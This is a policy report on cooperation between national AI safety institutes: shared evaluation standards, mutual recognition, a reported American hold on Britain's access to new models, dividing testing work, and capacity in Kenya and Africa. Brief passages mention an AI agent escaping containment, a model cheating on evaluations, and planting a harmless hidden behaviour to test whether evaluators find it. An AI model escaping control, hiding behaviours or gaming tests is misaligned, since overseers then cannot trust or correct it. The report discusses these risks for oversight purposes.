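A common standard would make scores easier to compare, and a small institute could use a method that it couldn't afford to develop. A developer that sells a model in several countries would save money if one test satisfied all of them. Raconteur reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had objected to the lack of standardisation between the British and American institutes, but it quoted neither company.

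Institutes would first have to agree on whether a score describes a model's performance on the test's own questions or on similar questions in general. If a model gets the same 50 of 100 questions right every time, its score on that test is certain, but its expected score on similar questions has a margin of error of about 10 points. In AI 800-3, NIST used results from 22 frontier models on three benchmarks to illustrate a statistical method that often measures this uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

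Institutes that all use the same test also share its errors. Suppose a test has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability. If three institutes use it and it fails in the same way for each, the chance that all three miss the ability is still 20%. If they use three different tests, each with a 20% chance of missing it and with independent errors, that chance falls to 0.2³, or 0.8%. Real tests are rarely that independent, because institutes share software such as Inspect and often use the same public benchmarks, but even partly independent tests would help.

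Risks also differ between countries and uses. EPIC (2026), an American privacy group, joined 17 other civil society organisations in asking NIST to encourage benchmarks for particular fields, such as housing and lending. AI 200-2, a draft that NIST (2026) opened for comment on 7 August, takes a similar approach. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), it gives organisations a four-stage method for building their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests.

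As Corporate Compliance Insights reported, the same draft warns that a measure can stop being useful once it becomes a target. A developer that knows which test its product will be judged on has a strong incentive to prepare the model for that test. Formal standards also change slowly. The South Korean laboratory ETRI worked on one specification for five years, far longer than the British cyber ranges stayed unsolved.

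Institutes would probably gain most from standardising how they record and report tests, while continuing to write different questions and attacks. They could still compare results across their private tests if they ran some of the same models on all of them and linked the tests with item response theory, the method used in the American assessment of GLM-5.2.

The case for a single minimum standard is much stronger for containment. An agent that escapes from one institute can harm people anywhere, and better security at another institute won't protect them.

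### What mutual recognition needs

Medicines regulators already rely on each other's work. Under an agreement between the EU and the United States, each side can use the other's inspections of medicine factories instead of sending its own inspectors. The two sides signed the first version in 1998 but had to revise it in 2017, and the American regulator finished recognising the inspectorates of all the member states only in July 2019. Before that, the two sides compared their laws and procedures, and American officials observed audits of European inspectorates.

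The agreement covers manufacturing quality, not whether a medicine is safe and effective enough to sell. Each side can still carry out its own inspections. AI institutes could similarly accept each other's measurements without agreeing on a threshold. Britain might accept an American finding that a model completes a certain attack in 60% of attempts and still disagree about whether that is too dangerous.

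Accreditation bodies also assess testing laboratories against ISO/IEC 17025, a standard that covers staff, equipment, methods and impartiality. The laboratories take part in proficiency tests, in which an organiser sends the same sample to every participant and compares their results.

The Network's joint exercises could develop into proficiency tests, but every institute would have to run the models itself, and there is no record of Canada or Kenya having done so. The organiser would also need a task with a known answer. For example, it could train a harmless hidden behaviour into an open model and see which institutes found it.

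AI institutes would have to solve two problems that are less serious for medicines inspectors. A factory usually changes little in the month after an inspection, but a developer can change a model or its filters overnight. A recognised result would therefore have to name the exact version and settings tested, and expire after any substantial change. Regulators also need to see the evidence behind a result they rely on. Medicines inspectors can exchange reports in confidence, but an institute may be unable to show a foreign partner the logs of a classified test.

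Recognition also has little practical effect where no test is compulsory. Britain doesn't require any test of a frontier model, so a developer would save little work if Britain formally accepted a foreign test. The European Commission can order evaluations and Australia plans to make them compulsory, so an agreement between those two could save companies real work. They could begin with automated tests of released models. The Network already has a common method for these tests, and they often involve no dangerous information.

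## The American hold on British access to new models

Institutes can apply shared methods only to models they can access. In September 2026 the press reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute until American agencies had reviewed them. On 12 October a British minister announced that the institute was testing the latest models, but the government published no agreement that would prevent another such request.

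### The episode by date

In April, the institute was the only government institute outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos Preview for safety testing. Its findings attracted attention abroad. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said many countries were "extremely interested" in learning from the institute, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

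American policy became stricter in June, when President Trump ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its most advanced models and the company disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users, as The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) reported. The restrictions were temporary, and the British institute was running Mythos 5 in its tests in July. That month, Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

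The table shows what happened next and who vouched for it.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1 to American organisations only | Anthropic's announcement |
| Early September | The British institute tests OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release | Cabinet Office; letter from the institute's director |
| 24 September | Politico reports the White House request | Two unnamed people, one of them a senior American official |
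| 25 September | Bloomberg reports that Britain has confirmed the story | One unnamed British official |
| 11 October | The Telegraph reports that Britain will have early access again | Newspaper report |
| 12 October | AI minister Kanishka Narayan says the institute is testing the latest models | Minister, on the record |

### What officials confirmed

The best-established fact is that Britain did not get access to Mythos 5.1. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access to it. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* noted that Anthropic had never before left the institute out of its pre-release tests. But according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, de Zoete also wrote that the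 institute still had early access to some of the world's most capable models, including GPT-6 Astra.

Reports of the White House request rely on unnamed sources. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* shows that Reuters was relaying Politico's report and had no immediate reply from the White House or the companies. Politico wrote that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Business Standard carried the British official's confirmation, so the request was very likely real. However, neither government published it, so outsiders don't know when it was made, how it was worded or whether it had a time limit.

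It is less certain that the request explains the loss of Mythos 5.1. Anthropic gave the institute no reason, according to Bloomberg. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reported that Anthropic said in its announcement that it was working with the US government to give more domestic and international partners access "as quickly as possible". This suggests that the government had a say in who received the model. Unnamed British officials had instead suspected a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies.

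The senior American official told Politico that reviewing models first had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". Yet Britain tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. American agencies may have reviewed it first, or the policy may have been less consistent than the official claimed.

Ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more generally. Narayan said the government had worked with the United States "to retain access", while Bloomberg, in a story carried by NDTV Profit, described a reversal of American policy. According to The Indian Express, the only model Narayan named was Gemini 4 Argon, made by Google, which was not one of the two companies in the reported request. On 1 December the institute published results for GPT-6.2 Astra, which was better evidence that OpenAI was sharing new models. Narayan did not say whether Britain would receive Mythos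 5.1.

The 17 days between the Politico and Telegraph reports therefore don't measure how long the hold lasted. When Narayan spoke, American organisations had had Mythos 5.1 for almost six weeks.

### The case for securing American systems first

According to the senior official, the White House wanted to review new models and secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. This argument is serious because a model that finds unknown flaws in software is dangerous until somebody repairs them, and each additional organisation that receives the model increases the risk of theft or an accident from careless testing. The British institute's July incident showed that such accidents happen and would have been a reasonable concern, though no American official seems to have cited it in public.

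A short delay might also do Britain little harm. Criminals can't buy a model that isn't on sale yet, and many of the repairs that American companies make will protect British users of the same software. Asking an ally to wait was consistent with Executive Order 14409, which already provided for up to 30 days of government access before a developer released a powerful model to anyone else.

The British argue that early foreign testing also makes Americans safer. After the July incident, Narayan told The Indian Express that finding new behaviour and sharing the findings was "exactly what AISI was set up to do". When the institute finds a weakness in a model's safeguards before release, fixing it protects people in every country where the company sells the model. The American centre has much less money than the British institute. The National Security Agency may have far more, but a second team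 with different methods can still find faults that the first missed.

Delay also does more harm than the American argument implies. If American agencies use all 30 days and the company releases the model the next day, a British test that begins after their review will be too late for the company to fix any problems before release. American organisations were already using Mythos 5.1 while British defenders waited. Britain could repair shared software when its makers released updates, but it couldn't use the model to look for mistakes in how its own hospitals or power stations had set up their systems.

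The American case is strongest for a brief head start when a model has found serious flaws that haven't been fixed. It doesn't justify making Britain wait for the whole review. Both countries could test at the same time, and the United States could require British testers to keep the model off the internet and report flaws in American systems to American agencies first.

### Voluntary access and a third government

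Before September, the British debate was mainly about whether companies would choose to cooperate. After the White House request, even a company that wanted to share a model might decide that doing so was unwise. Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, citing Politico, said the companies had to choose between withholding models from a well-resourced tester and displeasing the Trump administration.

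Britain has much less leverage over AI companies than the United States does. Its institute can offer a company free testing and some credibility, while the White House showed in June that it could cut off a company's foreign customers. A voluntary agreement with a company gives Britain no claim on the American government, and it creates no legal duty that the company could cite to refuse a request from Washington.

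Diplomacy restored access. The Telegraph wrote that Narayan had lobbied for it, and he said a meeting between technology executives and King Charles III had helped the talks. Relying on diplomacy gives the institute little protection, since a future minister may have less success with a future administration. Asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

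### Canada and the other middle powers

The day after Narayan's announcement, Britain and Canada renewed a partnership that they had first announced in 2024. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) lists three areas of work:

- The two countries will collaborate on security standards that work together, so that each can recognise appropriate practices in the other.
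- They will share more information, using the channels of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance for sensitive reports.
- Their institutes will hold regular exchanges on AI's abilities, risks and evaluation methods.

The British and Canadian governments are only "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. The announcement contains no budget, deadline or promise of model access for either institute. The cooperation could help Canada learn from British tests of American models if the companies and the United States let Britain share the results.

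Britain was interested in such partners before the hold. In April Kendall named France, Germany and Canada as "middle powers" that Britain would work with on AI security, and insisted that this would not weaken its relationship with the United States. However, Britain has been selective about joining them. On 21 September, three days before Politico's report, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. It asks companies for mandatory testing before deployment and enough access for independent evaluators, and asks UN members to explore a new international institution that could set standards and enable verification.

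The call had 22 signatories, including the leaders of Canada, Germany, Australia and Singapore and the president of the European Commission. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The call isn't binding and doesn't define which models are powerful enough to require action.

### The Paris call of November 2026

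French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting of about 50 participants on 9 November, some of them attending by video. The meeting produced the Paris call for AI safety and security. Companies also signed it, which they had not done with the September statement. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) describes the main commitments.

Governments, developers and researchers are to set up a common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks, building on the work of the Network of institutes. They will publish non-sensitive results in a standard format, collect them in a public repository and strengthen early warnings of serious incidents. Developers promise to disclose known risks, make it easier for qualified independent experts to evaluate their models, and have ways of shutting the models down. Governments promise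 to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including across borders, and plan secure channels for whistleblowers.

Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026) reports that the Canadian prime minister's office listed the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands as signatories. Ten companies signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. BetaKit reported that the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not signed. The American treasury secretary and Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, took part in the meeting, but Britain wasn't on the Canadian list either. Japan's position is unclear, since Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* names it among the first supporters, but the Canadian list doesn't include it.

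The call is voluntary, and the French communiqué included no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, agreed with its contents but told Global News that it would not work without regulators to follow up.

It probably wouldn't have prevented the September hold. As ABC Color describes the promise on independent evaluation, Anthropic could keep it by letting only American experts test a model. The public repository might help more. If developers published comparable results there, an institute without access would at least learn something about a model's dangers, though the most worrying results would presumably stay secret.

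### Four principles for the G20

Britain has its best chance to shape an international agreement in 2027, when it leads the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. On 30 November Burnham set out four principles, which UA.News listed as transparency, control at every level, outside checks on developers' risk management and using AI for good. He wants the G20 to agree on a compact based on them. WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* reported that leaders would ratify the compact at their summit in Manchester in November 2027.

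So far the principles commit only the British government, and only politically. Burnham had also spoken at the United Nations in September of securing the "access" that Britain needed to prepare, according to the Lithuanian report *Andy Burnhamas* on diena.lt. Access isn't one of the four principles, but outsiders can hardly verify how a developer manages risk without it. An agreement would therefore help the institute much more if it specified which outsiders could see a model, and when.

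Trump is the most obvious obstacle, since in September he dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme". According to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), the British government now speaks of a "coalition of the willing", a phrase that suggests it doesn't expect every G20 member to join. A coalition without the United States could coordinate its own rules and tests but couldn't stop another American hold. Burnham has said the world can't wait until the 2027 summit to act, and planned to present his ideas at a G20 meeting in Florida in December 2026.

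The ten Dumfries House Principles, which the King presented to technology executives on 4 December, are a separate document. They say that humans must stay in control of AI and that developers and deployers share responsibility for foreseeable harm. Their supporters did not intend them as the basis of a regulatory system.

### Remedies for a country without leading developers

Legal powers would help most against an informal American request to withhold a model. If British law required Anthropic to give the institute a model before selling it in Britain, the company could tell the White House that it had no choice. The law would help much less against a formal American order, because Anthropic would then have to break one country's law, and it has far more to lose in the United States.

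A government can also make testing a condition of **market access**. The European Union has more leverage here than Britain because its market is larger, and several middle powers could increase theirs by setting the same condition. But neither a joint condition nor a British law on sales would have given Britain access to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic wasn't offering to British customers. Refusing a model might also deprive British companies and agencies of one they need against cyberattacks. According to Head Topics' *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control*, a repost of a Reuters story, Burnham said that Britain had suffered more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

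The British institute's expertise gives both the company and the American government a reason to include Britain, and is probably part of why the institute received Mythos Preview when others did not. But the institute was no less skilled in September than in April, so expertise can't protect it from a change of policy in Washington.

Britain can test open models without anyone's permission. If these models stay four to seven months behind the best closed models, they will match Mythos 5.1 between about January and April 2027. Testing them would show Britain what criminals could download. But the tests would come too late to help it prepare for the first attacks by users of a closed model, and they couldn't reveal weaknesses in that model's safeguards.

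A group of countries could also build its own frontier model. *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025) argues that countries other than the United States and China probably have enough existing and planned computing power to do so within a few years if they pool it, but that they would need much more investment to keep up afterwards. It notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in such countries. Some of these researchers have moved to American companies and may not want to return. A shared model would reduce dependence on American products, but the institute would still need access to American models to know what they can do.

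**A shared access agreement** with the United States would best address the September problem, because it would include the government that intervened. In June, G7 leaders had proposed a "trusted partnership" for sharing frontier models. Britain could let the United States start a fixed number of days earlier in return for access to the same version before release. The agreement could also set security rules for British tests and require the United States to explain any refusal. The United States could still break or leave the agreement, especially after a change of president, so Britain would need to keep testing open models and might still want a law to deal with reluctant companies. But a written deadline would let the institute know when a delay had become a refusal, which it apparently could not tell in September.

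## Dividing the work between countries

No institute can test every model for every danger in every language, so each has to rely on others for some of this work, even though the American hold showed how risky it can be to depend on another country. The table compares what the Network's ten members could contribute.

| Member | Staff | Money | Tools and expertise | Access to models | Authority over developers |
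|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Over 100 technical staff (2026) | About £66 million a year (2026) | Inspect, cyber ranges | Voluntary, often before release | None |
| United States | 34 or about 60 (two foreign counts, 2026) | $10 million a year (November 2026) | Private software tests, measurement | Voluntary, before and after release | None |
| European Union | Over 40 in the AI Safety unit (2026) | Unclear | Panel of 60 experts; secure test systems under construction (September 2026) | Compulsory for models on the EU market | Fines, restriction, recall |
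| Japan | About 30 (March 2026) | About $60 million, including related work (2026) | Guides, free testing tool | Memorandum with Anthropic (2025) | None |
| South Korea | Seven in the evaluation office (September 2026) | Nearly $7 million (2026) | Korean-language questions | Agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind (2026) | None |
| Singapore | Unclear | Unclear | Method for testing finished products | Through companies that use AI | None |
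| France | Staff of four existing bodies | Unclear | Network security, measurement | Unclear | None |
| Canada | Unclear | C$50 million over five years (2024) | Advice on disclosure, analysis of logs | Unclear | None |
| Australia | Unclear | A$30 million (2025) | Experience of running hacking tests | Unclear | None; separate regulator announced |
| Kenya | No dedicated institute (2025) | Unclear | Fraud tasks, grading | Declaration with Anthropic (2026) | None |

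The institutes used to be more alike. In October 2024 CSIS reported that most had annual budgets of around $10 million and the more established ones had 20 to 30 staff. It considered these similarities a strong foundation for cooperation. Britain's institute was already an exception, with about £50 million a year. The Biden administration had asked Congress for an extra $47.7 million for the American institute and related work, but two years later the American centre still had $10 million.

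Institutes with unequal capacity can gain more by doing different jobs, if each has a particular skill or access that the others lack. Britain has spent years building cyber ranges. South Korea can judge answers in Korean better than most foreign testers, and Singapore can get access to finished products through the companies that use them. Legal authority is harder to share. The European Commission can order a test to enforce the AI Act or investigate a systemic risk in Europe, but it can't order one just because another country, such as Kenya or Japan, wants the result.

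### The proposals and what happened instead

Most proposals for dividing the work date from 2024, when the Network was preparing for its first meeting. In *AI Safety Institutes*, published by the OECD's AI policy site, Variengien and Martinet suggested that countries might specialise by region or by theme. A regional division suits language tests, since testers need to know how people in the region speak and what they use AI for. It makes less sense for tests of hacking ability, because a model that can break into a Japanese company's network can probably break into a French one.

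In *Safer together* (2024), The Future Society preferred that institutes specialise by theme. One might focus on responding to incidents and another on technical tests, so that they would compete less for the same few experts. It also warned that relying too much on partners in critical areas could be very damaging, because political shifts or diplomatic tensions might end the cooperation.

CSIS thought it was too early to assign fixed responsibilities, but recommended using each member's comparative advantage. The American, British and Singaporean institutes could do more at first, while Kenya and Australia could contribute in specialised ways. Members that invested more time, money and expertise would have a greater say, and new members might have to show a minimum level of ability before joining. CSIS wanted the United States to lead the Network, but to earn that role by committing the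 necessary resources.

Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, written for the think tank IAPS, proposed three levels of membership:

- **Core members** would have an established institute or an equivalent body. They would vote, lead working groups and have access to everything the members share, so they would need strong cybersecurity.
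- **Associate members** would have newer programmes, weaker security or difficult relations with core members. They would join working groups and receive some of the shared material, but could not vote.
- **Observers** could include companies, universities and international organisations. They would give advice and work on particular projects.

A secretariat would have permanent seats, probably for Britain and the United States, and one to three rotating seats for other core members.

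The Network has not publicly adopted these levels. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute still listed all ten members without ranking them. Under formal levels, Kenya might become an associate without a vote because it has no institute, even though it helped found the Network. Members' roles already differ informally in the joint exercises, where some run models while others translate, grade or write tasks.

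The plans for leadership only partly worked out. Britain became the Network's coordinator, and Singapore led or helped lead all three joint exercises. The United States did not take part in the third, so the expected British-American leadership did not last. Australia did more than CSIS had expected and ran hacking tests itself.

Institutes have also begun to divide work by theme, both in the joint exercises and in the open questions that Singapore, Canada and France each took up in 2026. But they are mainly dividing research and writing. No public agreement lets one institute stop testing for a danger because another already tests for it, though such agreements would save the most staff time.

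### How much specialisation saves

Suppose, using invented numbers, that institute A needs 6 staff-weeks to test a model's hacking ability and 4 to test it in a group of languages. Institute B needs 18 staff-weeks for the hacking test and 6 for the language test. Each institute has 60 staff-weeks a year, and both want every model to have both tests.

Working alone, Institute A needs 10 staff-weeks to test each model and can test 6 models a year. Institute B needs 24 staff-weeks per model and can test 2.5 a year. If A runs only the cyber tests, B runs only the language tests, and they share their results, both get full results for 10 models a year.

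B is slower at both tests, but specialisation still helps. B could do three language tests in the time it needs for one cyber test, while A could do only one and a half. A therefore has a comparative advantage in cyber tests, and B in language tests. Part of the gain comes from sharing results. Even without specialising, the institutes would cover 8.5 models if they divided up a list and each did both tests on its own share.

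These figures assume that A and B accept each other's results without checking them. If each repeats a share *r* of the other's tests, B needs 6 + 18*r* staff-weeks per model and is the slower partner. The number of models the pair can cover is therefore:

*n* = 60 ÷ (6 + 18*r*)

| Arrangement | Models with both tests |
|---|---|
| A alone | 6 |
| B alone | 2.5 |
| Specialisation without checks | 10 |
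| Each repeats a tenth of the other's tests | 7.7 |
| Each repeats a quarter | 5.7 |

If the institutes repeat more than about 22% of each other's work, A covers more models by working alone. B still gains from the arrangement, so the two may disagree about whether it is worthwhile. If they repeat a quarter of the work, A has about 20 staff-weeks left over and could use them to take on some of the language tests, which would raise the total to about 7.1 models.

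Quicker checks would help more. If B could check a cyber test from A's logs in 4.5 staff-weeks instead of repeating it in 18, the pair could check a quarter of the tests and still cover 8.4 models. B can find a faulty set-up or a cheating model from the logs, but can't learn from them what a better prompt would have brought out. B should therefore repeat a few tests in full, especially when a result is surprising. Trusting each other's results saves time only if the partners have agreed on methods beforehand and can see each other's evidence.

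Specialisation also requires shared access to models. If A gets a model three weeks before release and B gets it on the day, the developer will learn about dangerous answers in B's languages too late to fix them before launch. Each developer would have to agree to give the model to both institutes before release, or at least let A run B's questions. Adan and colleagues noted that companies might be less willing to accept voluntary testing if they knew the results would be shared widely. An agreement could reduce this reluctance by specifying who receives the results and how much detail they get.

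The third requirement is a **backup** in case a partner leaves. If the partnership ends, A can test only 6 models a year instead of 10, and B only 2.5 instead of 10, or none if its cyber specialists have found other jobs. The weaker institute therefore gains more from specialisation but also risks more. B could keep its skills by doing one full cyber test a year, but would then have time for only seven language tests. Partners could reduce the risk with less work by giving each other copies of their test software and promising a year's notice before leaving. Neither measure would help if a third government cut off access to the models.

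### What to share, repeat and keep at home

The right division depends on how much harm a wrong result could do and how much secret information the test needs.

| Arrangement | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Share | Test software, translations, definitions of incidents, language tests, tests of released open models |
| Repeat in at least two countries | Cyber and biological tests of the most capable models, tests of their safeguards, any result that could justify an emergency measure |
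| Keep in each country | Tests that use national secrets, assessment of the country's own networks, decisions on acceptable risk |

Sharing works best where others can easily find a mistake. If Singapore publishes a poor result for an open model, Canada can download the model and repeat the test. Adan and colleagues also considered it low-risk to share test software, definitions of incidents, standards for evaluation and lessons from setting up an institute.

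Repeating tests is expensive, so institutes should save it for the dangers where a second opinion matters most. For example, Britain and the United States could both test a new model's hacking ability and leave most of the language tests to Japan, South Korea and Kenya.

Adan and colleagues thought that institutes might share methods for testing national security risks only if their countries already exchanged intelligence and had suitable security. This restriction is sensible but would divide the Network. Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia share intelligence through the Five Eyes alliance, but Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Kenya are outside it and would need separate arrangements. Their institutes could still receive short warnings that leave out the attack methods, for instance that a model can take over a certain type of computer network and that companies should fix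 particular flaws.

The same proposal left the question of how much risk is acceptable outside the Network, because the answer depends on values as well as evidence. A country that relies on foreign tests therefore needs a few officials who can understand the results and explain them to ministers. Each country also needs people who know its own computer systems. Kenya, for example, can't use the British security agency's judgement about company networks to work out how well its own hospitals or mobile payment services would withstand an attack.

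### Kenya and countries with little capacity

Most countries can't do frontier testing by themselves. The World Internet Conference found that fewer than 40% of the 24 countries it examined had fairly stable arrangements for attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses and auditing their safety. It linked the uneven progress to the work's dependence on specialist teams, accumulated tools and steady investment. Only seven of the countries had fairly stable arrangements for sharing information about risks across borders and holding joint exercises.

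Kenya is the Network's only African member. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) cites an index in which only 11 of 41 African countries showed any activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. Kenya was the only one with evidence in all three categories the index examined: government policies, government action and work by others. The data ended in 2023, so it may miss newer work in other countries.

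Kenya has been active in diplomacy but is still developing its own rules. Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* reported on 17 September 2026 that Kenya was preparing a declaration on cooperation with countries including Australia and Britain, and was particularly interested in protecting children. The Standard's *Kenya moves towards AI policy as new report shows growing capabilities* reported that the country's national AI policy was still a draft that month, and that ministers had to approve it before the public could comment.

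On 22 September Kenya also signed a declaration with Anthropic that covers safety and evaluation. *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic* (Whitehead, 2026) mentions no funding, computing power or timetable. Such an agreement might give Kenyan testers access they couldn't get through the Network, but they would depend on the company whose models they want to judge.

Kenya could contribute most in areas that foreign institutes know little about, such as African languages. A 2025 study cited in Capital FM's *Africa is racing to write AI rules, but who are they for?* found that AI models supported only 42 of about 2,000 African languages, and only four of them consistently. Swahili was one of the four, so Kenya could start with Swahili, which models already handle fairly well, and add other languages later. Testing in the unsupported languages may be more urgent if companies start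 selling products in them.

### Starting with the decision

The French institute advises testers to begin with the decision that a test will inform, and with a light test. This advice is especially useful for countries with little capacity. According to the AI Security Institute's summary, testers should also be clear about who will use the result and state the limits of their work.

Suppose Kenya's health ministry is deciding whether to try a chatbot that answers pregnant women's questions in Swahili. It decides beforehand to reject the chatbot if more than 5% of its answers are dangerous. Midwives write 60 realistic questions and mark the answers. A chatbot that gave dangerous answers 5% of the time would have only about a 4.6% chance of giving none across 60 independent questions (0.95⁶⁰), so a result with no dangerous answers would be fairly good evidence for starting a small trial. Three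 dangerous answers would be inconclusive and justify a larger test, while ten would be enough to reject the chatbot. The ministry could run this test with midwives in a few days, without a supercomputer.

The advice is riskier to follow when testing for dangerous abilities, which a light test can easily miss. Kenya would do better to start with the British institute's results on hacking. Those results may be enough to decide whether banks should fix known software flaws within hours. A Kenyan cyber test would be worth the money only if it could change that decision, for example by showing that local payment systems were easier or harder to attack.

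### A regional institute for Africa

Segun and colleagues proposed an African AI Safety Institute that would test locally developed models, study risks in the region and help governments respond to them. They wrote that it should also obtain enough computing power to evaluate frontier models, which few African groups can do now, and cited an estimate that less than 1% of the world's supercomputers are in Africa. They also proposed tests in more than 25 African languages, a system to detect AI-generated disinformation, and an annual African Union forum that could negotiate with technology companies on behalf of its members.

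Pooling would make this much more affordable. If the African Union's 55 members shared the cost equally, an institute with South Korea's 2026 budget would cost each about $127,000 a year, and one with the British institute's budget about $1.6 million. Equal shares would be unfair to the poorest members. South Korea's budget doesn't pay for much frontier testing, but that amount could pay for a good language and product-testing team. Agreeing on where to put the institute and which languages to test first may be harder than paying for it.

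Some smaller projects already exist. ITWeb's *UCT opens African hub to lead AI safety debates* (2025) described a three-year research hub at the University of Cape Town that will also test ways of reducing risks. On 27 October 2026 Eswatini launched an AI Safety and Standards Centre, partly to reduce dependence on foreign assessments. According to Omelo's *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre*, the centre's testing laboratory was still only a proposal. A regional institute could give such centres shared software and computing power without absorbing them. The Future Society pointed to the European Union's place in the Network as a model for regional bodies, although the EU has a budget, common laws and a large civil service that an African institute would lack.

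### Pooling, dependence and influence

The best argument for pooling is that most countries have no realistic alternative. If Kenya refused to rely on British cyber tests, it would have no comparable tests. Variengien and Martinet suggested lending experts and sharing technical tools to build up weaker institutes, which would make them less dependent on others. Adan and colleagues proposed joint funding so that members with little money could take part in working groups.

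Critics worry that the countries that pay for the tests will also decide what counts as safe. In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, Orembo (2026), who serves on the technical committee for Kenya's AI policy, objected to the assumption that countries already agree on what counts as safe. The joint exercises give this objection some support, since Kenya did not set the grading rules for its own fraud tasks. A model might pass every cyber test and still help someone flood a Kenyan election with false messages in a language the main testers don't read.

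CSIS's rule that influence should match contribution encourages members to invest, but the rule depends on how the Network measures contributions. In the earlier example, institutes A and B do the same amount of work and each supply half of the tests. If the Network counted only money or computing power, it would undervalue B's knowledge of languages, which other members might find hard to replace.

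The Network could treat access and voting separately. It can reasonably keep weapons data from a member with poor cybersecurity, but that member can still help decide which harms to study and how to mark answers in its own languages. The IAPS proposal combines the two by giving votes only to core members. Separating them would let Kenya influence the tests its citizens depend on without giving it material it couldn't protect. This might slow decisions, so a small group could still manage urgent cyber tests.

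Countries that feel ignored can join or form other bodies. According to the World Internet Conference, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai in July 2026 to found the World AI Cooperation Organization. In September South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, proposed that BRICS, a group that includes China, India, Egypt and Ethiopia, create a mechanism for independent scientific evaluation of AI. He also called for investment in developing countries' AI capacity. Neither plan yet replaces a working laboratory. The news site iAfrica.com noted in *Ramaphosa Proposes BRICS Mechanism for Independent Scientific Evaluation of AI* that South Africa had no national AI policy. It had withdrawn its draft in April because the reference list contained invented academic sources.

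A second group of testers could still be useful. It would give smaller countries another source of results if the Network stopped sharing its own, and its different methods might catch errors. But if the two groups used incompatible methods, a country with six evaluators would have to satisfy both or choose between them. Kenya could make this easier by offering the same language tests, with the same logs and marking rules, to any group that wanted them.
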